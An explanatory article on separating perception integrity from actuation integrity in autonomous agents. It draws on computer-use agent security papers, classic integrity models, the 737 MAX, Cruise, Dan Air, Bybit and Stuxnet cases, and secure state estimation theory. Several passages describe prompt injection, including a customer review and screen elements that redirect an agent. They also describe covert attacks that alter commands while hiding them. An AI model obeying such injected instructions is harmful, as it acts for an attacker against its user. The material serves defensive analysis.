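# Separating perception integrity from actuation integrity in autonomous agents

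## What are perception integrity and actuation integrity?

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that observes its surroundings, chooses what to do and does it without a person directing every step. Examples include delivery drones and computer-use agents, which are AI agents that read a screen or page and act by clicking, typing or calling tools. Both kinds can go wrong in what they perceive or in what they do. A drone's estimate of its position may be wrong, which is a problem of perception integrity, or the estimate may be right while the motors do something the autopilot never ordered, which is a problem of actuation integrity. Engineers can treat the two as separate security problems or as one.

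### The loop and the two properties

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) describes the working cycle of a computer-use agent in notation that also fits a robot. At each step the environment is in a state *s*, such as the true contents of a shop's database or the true positions of a car and the people near it. The agent receives only an observation *o* = obs(*s*), where obs is whatever produces the screenshot, camera frame or position fix. It uses *o*, its instructions and its memory of earlier steps to form an intended action *a*, such as "press Save". It then turns *a* into an executed command *l*, such as a click at certain coordinates or a voltage on a motor. The command changes the environment's state, and the cycle starts again. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same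 loop for commercial agents, and roboticists call it sense-plan-act.

An agent has perception integrity when the state it bases its actions on matches the real state in the ways that matter to those actions, even under attack. It has actuation integrity when the effects it produces are permitted and are the ones it chose.

Perception integrity requires more than accurate observation. A screenshot can reproduce a web page exactly while the page itself shows a false price. Sensor spoofing feeds a sensor false signals so that the reading itself is false. In both cases, the agent acts on false information about the world.

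Actuation integrity has two parts, permission and faithful execution, and a system can have one without the other. An agent that sends money to a forbidden account exactly as it intended has executed faithfully without permission. An agent that may pay any supplier but pays the wrong one because of an error in grounding (the step that turns *a* into *l*) has permission but has not executed faithfully. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) tests a proposed step against one condition for authority and another for the change the step would make to the world. Permission also tends to be wider than any single action needs. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. For example, a click on "Confirm" inside a logged-in session carries whatever authority the session has. One way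 to narrow that authority is to use capabilities, which are unforgeable references that name an object and carry permission to use it.

Prompt injection, in which an agent treats text or images in the data it reads as instructions, fits the scheme less neatly. In an example from Choudhary and colleagues, a shopkeeper asks his agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field, but the review tells the agent to paste it into the Title field. The agent may read every word correctly and still obey the wrong person. Jones and colleagues add that the instructions need not arrive as text. An agent that interprets screenshots can pick them up from a tooltip or a banner, which a filter that inspects only text would miss. Prompt injection is a failure of perception if the state includes who wrote the words, and including that seems reasonable because authorship matters a great deal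 to what the agent should do. Choudhary and colleagues instead classify it as a breach of "generation integrity", their requirement that untrusted content influence the chosen action only in ways fixed beforehand.

That difference is typical, because none of these terms is standard. *Design-Time Quantification of Integrity in Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2017) repeats a remark by the computer scientists Clarkson and Schneider that they knew of no widely accepted definition even of "integrity". Aviation engineers use the word for something measurable. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2023) explains that in satellite navigation, "integrity risk" is the probability that a monitor misses a fault for longer than a set time to alert. Jones and colleagues classify spoofed buttons as "perception–execution mismatch". *From Agent Failure Paths to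 Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers, including sensing and actuation.

### Attackers, compromised parts and honest error

An attacker in the environment controls some of what the agent observes but nothing inside the agent. Choudhary et al. and Jones et al. both assume such an attacker, who can write web pages or reviews but cannot alter the model or the software that runs it. The attacker in *Secure-CUA* is fairly strong because they may know the whole design, including its defences, and may adapt the content as the agent proceeds.

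An attacker who compromises a component may be able to violate both kinds of integrity. For example, malicious code in a flight controller can change *l* after the agent has chosen *a*, and it may also be able to falsify *o*. *Design-Time Quantification of Integrity in Cyber-Physical-Systems* considers an attacker who changes both measurements and control signals.

An autonomous agent can make errors without being attacked, as when a model misreads a digit or a robot's position estimate drifts. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a common case in which a perception module passes on a position without its uncertainty, and the planning software then treats that position as certain. Choudhary and colleagues list the model among the trusted parts of their system, by which they mean that nobody has tampered with it. They state explicitly that the model may still make wrong decisions.

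Which defences work depends on whether an error comes from a fault or an attack. Independent faults in two sensors rarely produce the same wrong answer, so comparing the sensors catches many of them, but an attacker who can reach both sensors can make them agree on a wrong answer.

### One purchase, four outcomes

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a certain kettle if it costs at most $50. The user has allowed the agent to buy from a particular shop, which actually charges $80 for the kettle.

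| Perception | Actuation | What the agent reads | What it intends | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | $80 | Leave the page | It leaves; no purchase |
| Corrupted | Sound | $45, from a false price label | Buy one kettle | It buys one kettle for $80 |
| Sound | Corrupted | $80 | Leave the page | The click lands on "Buy now"; one kettle for $80 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | $45, then a false receipt for $45 | Buy one kettle | The command orders ten kettles for $800 |

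The false label and the misdirected click put the same $80 charge on the user's card, but they leave different traces. After the misdirected click, the agent's log contains an intention to leave and a command that bought something, so a program that compared the two would find the fault. The same comparison would find no fault after the false label, because the agent meant to buy, had permission to buy, and did buy.

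When both perception and actuation are corrupt, the false receipt also hides the damage from anyone who relies on the agent's own observations. Control theorists call this a covert attack, in which the attacker alters actuator commands and falsifies sensor readings to conceal the effect. Two faults can also cancel each other out. If the agent decides to buy because of a false price but its click misses the button, the user keeps the money. A good outcome is therefore weak evidence that either property held.

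An agent with both perception integrity and actuation integrity can still make a bad purchase. It might read the $80 price correctly, misunderstand the instruction and buy the kettle anyway. Neither property covers such failures of judgement.

### Two older models of integrity

Computer scientists were asking which inputs a system should trust long before AI agents existed. In the 1970s the US Air Force sponsored work on computers that could hold classified material, and K. J. Biba considered how to protect such a system's data from corruption as well as from leaks. His model, published in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), gives every running program and every file an integrity level, il, that ranks its trustworthiness. Under the strict version of the policy, a program *p* may read a file *f* only if *f* is at least as trustworthy as *p*, or il(*p*) ≤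 il(*f*), and may write to *f* only if *f* is no more trustworthy than *p*, or il(*f*) ≤ il(*p*). The level cannot rise along any chain of such reads and writes, so low-integrity data cannot reach anything ranked above it.

The strict policy is too restrictive for the kettle example, because an agent that holds a payment card could not read a product page that strangers can edit. Biba offered two looser policies. Under the "low-water mark" policy, the agent may read the page, but its integrity level then drops to the page's level and it loses the right to use the card. Under the "ring" policy, it may read anything and keep its level, provided it validates what it reads. Ordinary computer-use agents work under something close to the ring policy, and prompt injection succeeds because language models are bad at this validation. A useful agent needs a narrow exception to the strict policy. Security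 researchers call this endorsement, an explicit decision to let untrusted data influence a trusted result in a stated way.

The same ranking works for physical sensors. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) labels any sensor that an attacker might control as low-integrity and requires that its readings not affect the system's high-integrity state. But the ranking reflects only how much data is trusted, so high-integrity data can still be false. If an honest employee mistypes a price in the shop's best-protected database, the error passes all of Biba's checks.

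David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney addressed that difficulty in 1987. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) reprinted their paper in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, together with the findings of a workshop on it. Their model comes from bookkeeping. Users work with important data only through certified programs, each of which must take the data from one valid state to another, just as a double-entry posting changes two accounts at once so that the books still balance. If the data start out valid and only these programs can change them, by induction they remain valid. Clark and Wilson call this internal consistency.

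External consistency is the correspondence between a data item and the thing in the world that it represents. Clark and Wilson held that a computer cannot verify this directly, because computers do not normally have sensors on the real world. In their purchasing example, if one clerk can authorise an order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and approve the payment, that clerk can pay a fictitious company for goods that never came, and the books will balance. The remedy is largely outside the software. A firm gives the steps to different people, so that a false record requires a conspiracy, and from time to time it counts the stock in the storeroom.

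Today's agents do have sensors, if cameras and screenshots count, but this changes Clark and Wilson's premise more than their conclusion. A screenshot is another record, and something else has to establish that it matches the world. Rules about permitted transactions cannot do this, because the clerk committed the fraud entirely through permitted transactions.

Katzke and Ruthberg record that one of the workshop's groups proposed giving each system a "reality domain", which sets how far the checking should go. For a keypunch operator, the test is whether the operator entered the data correctly. Whether the operator received correct information belongs to a wider domain. The definition of perception integrity sets a similar boundary with the words "in the respects that matter to its action". The kettle buyer needs to know what the shop will charge, but not whether the price is fair.

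### One problem or two?

The reasons for separating the two are largely practical. An attacker needs only a seller's account to plant a false price, but usually needs a foothold inside the agent to alter a command on its way out. A computer can exactly enforce permissions and restricted programs because they are rules about things inside the system, while finding out the true price, or a drone's true position, requires a second source, either another sensor or a person who goes and looks. Engineering teams tend to divide along the same line, with perception specialists on one side and control or access-control specialists on the other. Chen and colleagues note more generally that errors of perception, decision and execution do not respond to the same controls. If Clark and Wilson were right that software alone cannot secure external consistency, it would be odd to delay the half of the work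 that software can enforce until someone solves the other half.

The case against separating the two is that whether an action is safe depends on the state. *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (2023) presents a checker for motor commands that runs in a protected mode of the processor. When a task issues a command, the checker observes the system's current state and looks up whether the command is valid in that state. For a rover following a line on the floor, a left turn is valid only in some positions. The checker therefore also depends on perception, and a false reading can make it approve the wrong turn.

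Alglave and Cousot prove a general version. A sound guard, meaning one that never lets a bad action through, can accept an action only if it passes the checks in every possible world that would give the guard the same observation. If a page reading $45 is compatible with real charges of both $45 and $80, a sound guard on the $50 limit must refuse the purchase in both cases, and the user goes without a kettle even when it really costs $45. Tightening the permission does not help. The guard needs an observation that distinguishes the two worlds, such as the amount that the payment service is about to take.

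The boundary between the two properties depends on how the permission is worded. The purchase based on a false label preserved actuation integrity because the user had allowed purchases from the shop. If the permission had instead been "spend at most $50", the same $80 charge would have been forbidden, and the false observation would have caused a failure of actuation integrity.

Actuation also affects perception, because each command helps determine the next state and so the next observation. *Physical AI* mentions robots that move to sense better. A corrupted motor command can leave such a robot's camera pointing at the wrong thing. *Neither Layer Alone* (2026) takes the system-wide view furthest. It defines "agent epistemic integrity" as the property that an agent's working state stays coherent, inspectable and correctable enough for the actions it takes, and says that no individual component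 can ensure this.

Some rules can be checked without relying on observation. "Pay only the recipients on this list" can be checked without the web page, because the command includes the recipient's name. A spending limit can be too, if the command includes the true amount. "Brake when someone is in the road" does depend on observation, because a brake command contains no information about who is in the road. How much a separate defence of actuation can achieve depends on which kind of rule an agent mostly needs, and this probably differs a good deal between a payment agent and a car.

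## What happens when working machinery acts on a false observation?

In the kettle example, a false price label cost the user $80 although the agent's decision, permission and click were all in order. Aircraft, a driverless car and a cryptocurrency exchange have failed in similar ways. Investigators have worked out where most of these failures began, so we can ask whether tighter permissions would have prevented the damage.

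### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, minutes after leaving Jakarta. The crash killed 181 passengers and eight crew, according to World of Aviation (2019), which reprinted passages about the Indonesian investigators' final report. *Case Study Lion Air 610* (Albright, 2019) explains that the aircraft's larger engines would have made it unstable in some rare conditions, and that Boeing dealt with this in software to avoid a new type certificate and extra pilot training.

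The software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), lowers the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acts when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, becomes so steep that the wing may lose its lift. The aircraft has two vanes that measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time, and on this flight it used the left one. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT) found that the left vane read about 21 degrees too high. A workshop had calibrated it wrongly during a repair, and mechanics had fitted it the day before the crash.

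The aircraft was climbing at an ordinary angle, but its software received a false reading that indicated a stall. MCAS commanded the nose down, and the stabiliser moved as commanded. Whenever the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS paused for five seconds and then repeated the command, more than twenty times in all. Boeing had designed the system to move the stabiliser in response to such a reading, and regulators had certified the aircraft with it, so the movement was authorised and correctly executed even though the reading was false.

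To the pilots, the same event looked like an actuation fault, because the trim was moving without their command. Boeing had assumed that a crew would treat an MCAS malfunction like any other runaway trim motor and switch the motor off. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer, and Boeing's assessment had not considered repeated MCAS activation. The false reading had also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' airspeed displays disagree, so they faced several apparent faults at once. A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the previous evening, switched off the trim motor and landed safely.

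People still disagree about how much the pilots were to blame. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) lists poor training as a contributing factor, along with the sensor and the design, and Albright, who writes for pilots, worries that anger at Boeing will obscure the need for better training. The earlier crew's success partly supports him, but that crew had a third pilot in the cockpit to help with the diagnosis, and a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people, after MCAS acted on another false angle reading.

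Comparing the two vanes would have stopped the Lion Air sequence at the start, because the right vane was working. After the Indonesian report, Boeing announced that it had redesigned MCAS to stay inactive if the vanes disagree. Boeing also added two limits on actuation that apply even when the reading is false, so they can contain a failure of perception without detecting it. MCAS may now act only once for each high reading, and it may not move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column. With those limits, a false angle would still have pushed the nose down, but only once and by an amount the crew could have corrected.

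### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco

Driverless cars need a fallback for when the car is damaged or its software cannot carry on as planned, and a common one is to pull over to the side of the road. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, pulled over as a fallback while a pedestrian was underneath it.

A car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi. According to Fortune (2024), the robotaxi ran over her and stopped, misclassified the crash as a side impact, and then began to pull over while she lay pinned between its wheels. It dragged her 20 feet and injured her severely. The robotaxi had already reached a fairly safe state when it stopped, and its decision to pull over undid that.

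The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent traced the decision to three errors. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. Exponent also found that a camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view, but the software did not track them. The manoeuvre ended when a rear wheel spinning against her leg caused inconsistent readings from the wheel-speed sensors.

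Pulling over after a minor side collision was an approved response, and a sensible one, since a car that stays in a live traffic lane may cause a second crash. The motors and steering carried it out correctly. It was dangerous because it relied on nobody being under the car, which the designers had probably taken for granted. To choose between stopping and pulling over, the software needed information about what the car had hit and where that person or object was. A collision can make this information hard to get, because it can put a person where the sensors have a poor view or none.

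Staying still also depends on perception, though less than moving does. The car has to detect that a collision has happened, which this car did, and it has to recognize places where stopping is dangerous, such as a railway crossing. If Cruise had required a remote employee to look at the scene before a car moved after a collision, the errors about the woman's position and the point of impact would not have mattered, provided the employee could see her. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the collision software so that they would stay still in more situations like this.

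Regulators were also slow to learn what had happened. Fortune reports that Cruise at first told some of them only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. Cruise later published a summary of a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found that Cruise staff had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video of the whole event in meetings with officials but had not pointed out the dragging. The review found no evidence that they meant to mislead anyone. Press coverage added to the confusion. Luu read five news stories, then skimmed the Quinn Emanuel report, and concluded that four of the stories were probably written by people who had not read it.

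### False positions at sea and in the air

There are many suspected cases of satellite navigation spoofing, but few with a firm account of what the crew saw and did. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. A vice-president at the ship-tracking company Pole Star Global concluded that someone had introduced fake signals that gave the crew wrong positions, according to Schuler (2025) in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*. The vice-president called this jamming, which usually means drowning out the real signals with noise. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the ship's operator had not confirmed spoofing, though several independent analyses pointed to deliberate interference.

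Pole Star's evidence came from the ship's AIS, the transmitter that broadcasts its position. A false AIS track is good evidence that the broadcast position was wrong, but weaker evidence about why the ship ran aground. It doesn't show whether the officers were steering by that position, or whether they had checked it against radar or the view from the bridge.

On the night of 1 December 2025, the Romanian airline Dan Air flew an Airbus A319 from London Luton to Bacău with 96 passengers and five crew. *Atac de tip GPS spoofing asupra unui avion Dan Air* (Vulcan, 2026) quotes the interim statement of AIAS, Romania's civil aviation investigators. At 23:32 UTC, 88 nautical miles from Bacău, the crew received several alerts about faults in both GPS receivers. Later in the descent, air traffic controllers told them that radar showed the aircraft 3.5 to 4 nautical miles (about 7 kilometres) east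 of its normal path.

The crew responded by trying to verify their position, but they relied on the accuracy reported by the same navigation system. The display showed "ACCUR HIGH", with GPS as the primary source and an estimated error of 0.30 nautical miles, well inside the required 1.0. If the radar was right, the true error was more than eleven times the estimate.

Deșteptarea's *Serious Incident Involving Dan Air Airbus A319 During Approach to Bacău* reports that the controllers gave a warning at 23:45 and that the next alarm, a terrain warning from the ground-proximity system, came at 23:55. By then the autopilot had brought the aircraft down to 145 metres above the ground. The pilots disconnected the autopilot, climbed manually and landed safely at 00:20 under the controllers' guidance.

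Investigators have established the sideways error, the reassuring display and the low descent, but the evidence for spoofing is less direct. Dan Air named spoofing as the primary cause after an internal investigation and linked it to interference from the war in Ukraine. The AIAS passage that Vulcan quotes mentions only malfunctions of the navigation systems, and BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*, a notice from the French accident investigation bureau, describes a "GPS data disruption". Deșteptarea writes that the aircraft lost GPS and switched to other sources, which is hard to reconcile with a display that still gave GPS as the primary source.

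Spoofing fits the display better than jamming. When a receiver loses the satellites, the navigation system's estimate of its own error normally grows, but false signals that agree with one another can produce a wrong position with a small estimated error. Dan Air's explanation is therefore likely, though it does not establish who sent the signals or whether they meant to target this flight. The airline described interference over a wide area, which could have affected the flight without being aimed at it.

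On either explanation, the machinery worked as intended. The descent was part of a normal approach, and Dan Air found no permanent technical defect. A second GPS receiver gave no protection because it received the same signals as the first. The useful evidence came from sources other than GPS, including radar, which had shown the error ten minutes before the terrain warning. The runway also had a localizer, a radio beam from the ground that marks the centreline, and BEA records that the crew were still trying to line up with it when the warning sounded.

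Dan Air lists fatigue, the extra workload of a training check, strong trust in GPS and confirmation bias among the contributing factors, since the aircraft seemed to be flying normally. The most important safeguard would probably have been a rule telling the crew to abandon the approach when radar and GPS disagreed by several miles. The pilots and controllers discussed the problem during the flight over Romania but didn't resolve it. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, has since revised its bulletin on satellite-navigation interference to include standard phrases for such conversations and new training requirements.

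### The Bybit theft

Thieves stole nearly $1.5 billion in Ethereum cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025. SecurityWeek's *FBI Says North Korea Hacked Bybit as Details of $1.5B Heist Emerge* reports that the FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group it tracks as TraderTraitor. The FBI's notice covered the culprits and the movement of the stolen money. The account of how the thieves did it comes from post-mortems by Sygnia and Verichains, two security firms that Bybit brought in, and from Safe, whose software Bybit used to manage the wallet.

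The wallet was a program on the Ethereum network that acted only on instructions signed by several authorised people. Bybit's signers prepared and reviewed these instructions on a web page that Safe provided. The thieves compromised a Safe developer's computer and used that access to alter the page's code. The altered page worked normally for other customers. When Bybit's signers opened what they took to be a routine transfer to another of the exchange's wallets, the page displayed the expected amount and address but passed on a different instruction for signature, an instruction to replace the wallet's control program with one that the thieves had written.

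After the signers signed, the wallet verified their signatures and made the replacement. The thieves could then empty the wallet without further approval. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* records that Bybit's employees noticed a problem only after the funds had gone to the hidden addresses. Requiring several signatures protects a company against one dishonest or careless employee, but it offered little protection here because all the signers relied on the same page, much as the two GPS receivers over Romania relied on the same signals.

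Whether actuation integrity held depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the wallet program, it held completely, because the authorized signers gave an instruction and the wallet carried it out exactly. If the agent is the signers together with the page they worked through, both perception and actuation integrity failed, because the page sent a command the signers had not chosen. The second description is closer to what the thieves did, since they changed both the display and the outgoing instruction. But the first explains why nothing on the Ethereum network raised an alarm.

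A tighter permission would very likely have stopped this theft. The signers ordinarily moved money between Bybit's own accounts, but their signatures could authorise anything the wallet could do, including handing control of it to a stranger. Safe's wallets can run an additional program that vets each instruction, and such a program could have refused everything except transfers to listed addresses. It could have applied this rule using the instruction alone, regardless of what the signers saw. Bybit would have needed a separate, slower procedure for changing the list or the program, and thieves who knew of the rule would have tried to attack that procedure instead. A second, trustworthy display of the instruction might also have helped, if the signers could have understood it.

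### Stuxnet as a contrast

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. Analysts at the security company Symantec and the German control-systems specialist Ralph Langner worked out how it operated from its code. The worm infected the industrial controllers that ran the plant's equipment, where it could alter both the commands sent to the equipment and the readings sent back.

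One version of the attack changed the speed of the centrifuges. Their motors normally ran on a supply of about 1,064 hertz. The malicious code raised this to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, and weeks later lowered it to 2 hertz for 50 minutes, which nearly stopped the rotors. Meanwhile, it suspended the controller's legitimate program, which normally updated the speed shown to the operators, so their screens continued to show the last normal value.

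An older version attacked the valves that protect the centrifuges from excess pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to both the operators and the legitimate control program. That program kept running and issued reasonable commands based on the false readings, but the commands had no effect while the malicious code operated the valves.

No one at Natanz had chosen or permitted these commands, so actuation integrity failed first. The false readings concealed the failure, which makes Stuxnet a practical example of the covert attacks that control theorists study. In the Lion Air 737 MAX case, the false reading came first and produced the harmful command, so an accurate reading would have prevented it. Accurate displays at Natanz would not have prevented the first bad command, but they would have let the operators intervene and perhaps save many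 centrifuges.

Bybit's altered web page was technically similar to the controllers infected by Stuxnet, since it also changed a command and hid the change. But Stuxnet could operate the motors directly once it had infected the controllers, whereas the thieves who controlled the page couldn't move the money themselves and had to deceive people who could into doing it for them.

### Would tighter permissions have helped?

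The Bybit and Stuxnet cases were attacks on chosen victims. The Lion Air and Cruise cases began with faults, and Dan Air's flight probably encountered an attack that may have been aimed at another target. For each case, the table lists a restriction that could have prevented or limited the harm, and the information that restriction would need.

| Case | Origin | Possible restriction | What the restriction needs to know |
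|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Fault in a sensor | One limited nose-down command for each high reading | The size and number of the commands |
| Cruise | Errors in perception software | No movement after a collision until a person approves | That a collision has happened |
| Dan Air | Probably spoofing | No descent below a set height until lined up with the runway | The localizer signal and the height |
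| Bybit | Attack through a web page | Transfers to listed addresses only | The contents of the instruction |
| Stuxnet | Attack inside the controllers | A fixed range of motor speeds | The commanded speed |

In the Bybit, Stuxnet and 737 MAX cases, the restriction can work from the commands alone. This is surprising for the 737 MAX, because flying depends so heavily on the state of the aircraft. Nobody can tell from a nose-down command whether the aircraft is really about to stall, but designers can determine in advance how much nose-down trim a crew can overcome and limit MCAS to that amount. This limit also makes MCAS less able to help in a real stall.

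The restrictions for Cruise and Dan Air still depend on an observation, but one that is simpler or more independent than the one that failed. The robotaxi correctly detected that it had hit something, even though it was wrong about what had happened to the woman. The localizer's signal comes from a transmitter beside the runway, so false satellite signals do not alter it, although an attacker with the right equipment could imitate that signal too.

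Where the restriction runs matters as much as its wording. Stuxnet had taken over the controllers at Natanz and could also change settings on the motor drives, so a speed limit would have had to sit in separate hardware that the worm could not reprogram. Even there, it would not have stopped the older attack on the valves. Similarly, a list of approved addresses on Safe's web page would have protected nobody, because the page itself had been altered, but the altered page could not have changed the same list in the wallet program.

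These restrictions are easy to write after an accident. Before the crashes, Boeing's engineers did limit how far MCAS could move the stabiliser at a time. They first set the limit at 0.6 degrees, then raised it to 2.5 degrees during development, when test flights showed that the aircraft needed more help at low speed. They had a sound reason to loosen the limit, and they had not yet seen how much harm a false reading could do as a result.

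## When can sensing and control be secured separately in theory?

Boeing's redesigned MCAS has to shut off when its two angle-of-attack vanes disagree, because comparing two readings can show that one is wrong but not which one. A third vane would usually settle the matter. Control theorists have worked out the limits of this reasoning for machines with many sensors. For one class of machines, engineers who can find the true state despite false readings can then use an ordinary controller, without redesigning it for attacks, as long as the actuators carry out its commands.

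### How many false sensors can a machine tolerate?

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, model a machine whose state changes in steps:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B (u(k) + w(k))

y(k) = C x(k) + e(k)

The state x(k) is a list of numbers, such as a cart's position and speed at step k. The matrix A describes how the state changes without commands, B describes the effect of the commands u(k), and C describes what each sensor measures. The controller receives the readings y(k). An attacker can add w(k) to the commands, which breaches actuation integrity, and e(k) to the readings, which threatens perception integrity.

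Engineers who design for faults and rough conditions usually assume that disturbances are bounded or follow a known probability distribution. Fawzi and colleagues assume neither, and let the attacker add values of any size to the readings of at most q sensors. The defender does not know which sensors these are, but they stay the same throughout, which is realistic if taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state.

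If the actuators are sound, the defender can recover the exact state if and only if every nonzero state shows up in more than 2q sensors over time. In symbols, for every z other than zero,

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q

where T is the number of steps for which the defender has readings, and supp picks out the sensors whose reading is not zero.

The factor of two arises because an attacker can make two candidate states indistinguishable. If the difference between them, z, affects only 2q sensors, the attacker can corrupt half of those sensors to match the wrong state. Each state is then consistent with the readings if q sensors are false, so the defender cannot tell which state is correct.

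Suppose three thermometers measure the temperature of one tank. Any difference in temperature shows up in all three, and 3 is more than 2 × 1, so the true temperature can be recovered even if one thermometer is false. If they read 20, 20 and 35 degrees and at most one is false, the tank is at 20, because 35 would require two false readings. With two thermometers the condition fails, because 2 is not more than 2 × 1. If they read 20 and 35, either could be the false one.

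When the state has several parts, the number of false sensors a system can tolerate depends on what the sensors measure as well as how many there are. A cart with three position sensors can tolerate one false sensor, even though none of them measures speed, because changes in position reveal the speed. If one of them is replaced with a speedometer, the cart can tolerate none. The speedometer always reads zero for a stationary cart, whether the cart is at position 0 or position 5, so it cannot show which of the two remaining position sensors is false when they disagree.

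Fawzi and colleagues prove that q must always be less than half the number of sensors, and that almost all choices of A and C reach this maximum. Real machines can be exceptions. The researchers tested a standard model of an electricity network with 35 sensors, for which the general formula would allow 17 false ones. However, the state could not be recovered without one particular sensor, which measures the rotor angle of a generator, so they exempted it from attack. Their algorithm then recovered the state in every trial with up to four false sensors, and in more than 90% of trials with up to twelve.

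An ideal algorithm would find the smallest set of false sensors that explains the readings, but that search is NP-hard, so it can become impractically slow as the number of sensors grows. Fawzi and colleagues' algorithm instead minimises the total size of the discrepancies, which is fast to compute but sometimes tolerates fewer false sensors.

Because of noise, even two sound thermometers among the three will rarely agree exactly. *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) replaces the majority vote with a test over time. For each pair of sensors, a Kalman filter (a standard method of estimating a state from noisy readings) produces an estimate, and the algorithm accepts the pair if both sensors' errors over a long period are as small as ordinary noise would make them. An accepted pair may include the false sensor, but its other sensor is sound, and the test keeps the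 estimate close to what the sound sensor measured.

Over a long enough period, the average error is no worse than the defender could guarantee by knowing which sensors were false. The method can require a lot of computation. Three sensors need three filters, while 35 sensors with four possible false ones need 52,360. Mishra and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot foresee future noise, which seems a safe assumption.

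### The separation result

A defender who can recover the state can pass it to an ordinary controller, and the machine will behave as if the sensors had not been attacked. Fawzi and colleagues prove something close to the converse. If a controller of any design brings the state to zero fast enough despite attacks on any q sensors, the readings must contain enough information to recover the state. Engineers therefore lose no resilience by putting all the protection against sensor attacks in the estimator and connecting it to a standard controller.

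The proof compares two runs of the machine. If nobody could recover the state, an attacker could make some nonzero starting state indistinguishable from zero. One run starts in that state and the other starts at zero, and the attacker falsifies readings so that the controller receives the same ones in both. The controller therefore sends the same commands in both runs. In the run that starts at zero, the machine has to stay at zero, so the commands have no effect in either run. In the run that starts in the nonzero state, the state then changes only according to A and does not settle fast enough, so the controller fails.

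"Fast enough" here means that the state must shrink at each step by a factor smaller than the magnitude of every eigenvalue of A, or roughly, faster than any part of the machine's motion would die away on its own. Without this condition the result is false, and Fawzi and colleagues give a simple counterexample. In it, every part of the state halves at each step, each part has one sensor, and the controller does nothing. The machine settles whatever the sensors report, yet one false sensor is enough to make the state unrecoverable.

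The counterexample matters in practice because it describes machines that are safe when left alone. For such a machine, doing nothing is a secure policy that needs no perception. This policy fails for a drone, which needs active control to stay in the air.

The theorem separates estimator design from controller design, which is narrower than separating perception integrity from actuation integrity. It doesn't show how to secure the actions of a machine that needs active control without also solving its perception. If anything, it rules that out, because a controller can succeed despite false sensors only if it receives enough information to determine the true state.

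Some of the remaining assumptions are easier to relax than others. The model is linear, meaning that doubling a command doubles its effect, and the defender knows A, B and C exactly. The model also assumes no noise, although Mishra and colleagues show how to handle noise in estimation. The most restrictive assumption is that all the actuators are sound. Fawzi and colleagues exclude actuator attacks from this part of their work because, in general, no controller can stabilise a machine whose actuators an attacker controls. For example, if a machine has one motor and the attacker can make it push as hard as they like, better information will not let the controller stabilise the machine.

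Estimation alone is more robust. For almost all linear systems, the defender can recover the state if the false sensors and corrupted actuators together number fewer than half the sensors. In the electricity network, the number of generators under attack made little difference to the algorithm's success. A defender could therefore see an attack accurately but be unable to stop it through the same actuators.

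Control can also make estimation easier. Fawzi and colleagues consider a plant with a local controller, wired securely to the sensors, and a remote supervisor that receives the same readings over a vulnerable wireless link. They prove that engineers can usually choose a local controller that lets the supervisor tolerate the maximum number of false readings, while still setting almost freely how fast the plant settles. This controller changes how the parts of the state affect one another, so that each sensor's readings reveal more of the state over time. A control team working alone would have no reason to look for this design.

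### Attacking both sides at once

An estimator needs the commands the machine carried out as well as the sensor readings. If a command moved a cart two metres, the estimator must account for that movement before it can assess the sensors. An attacker who can alter both the commands and the readings can exploit this dependence in a covert attack.

A cart on a rail has position x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k). It starts at position 4, and its controller tries to bring it to 0 by commanding a move of half the reported distance at each step. The attacker adds 1 to every command and subtracts from each reading the total they have added so far.

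| Step | Reported position | Command sent | Command executed | True position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −2 | −1 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.125 | −0.063 | 0.938 | 5.125 |
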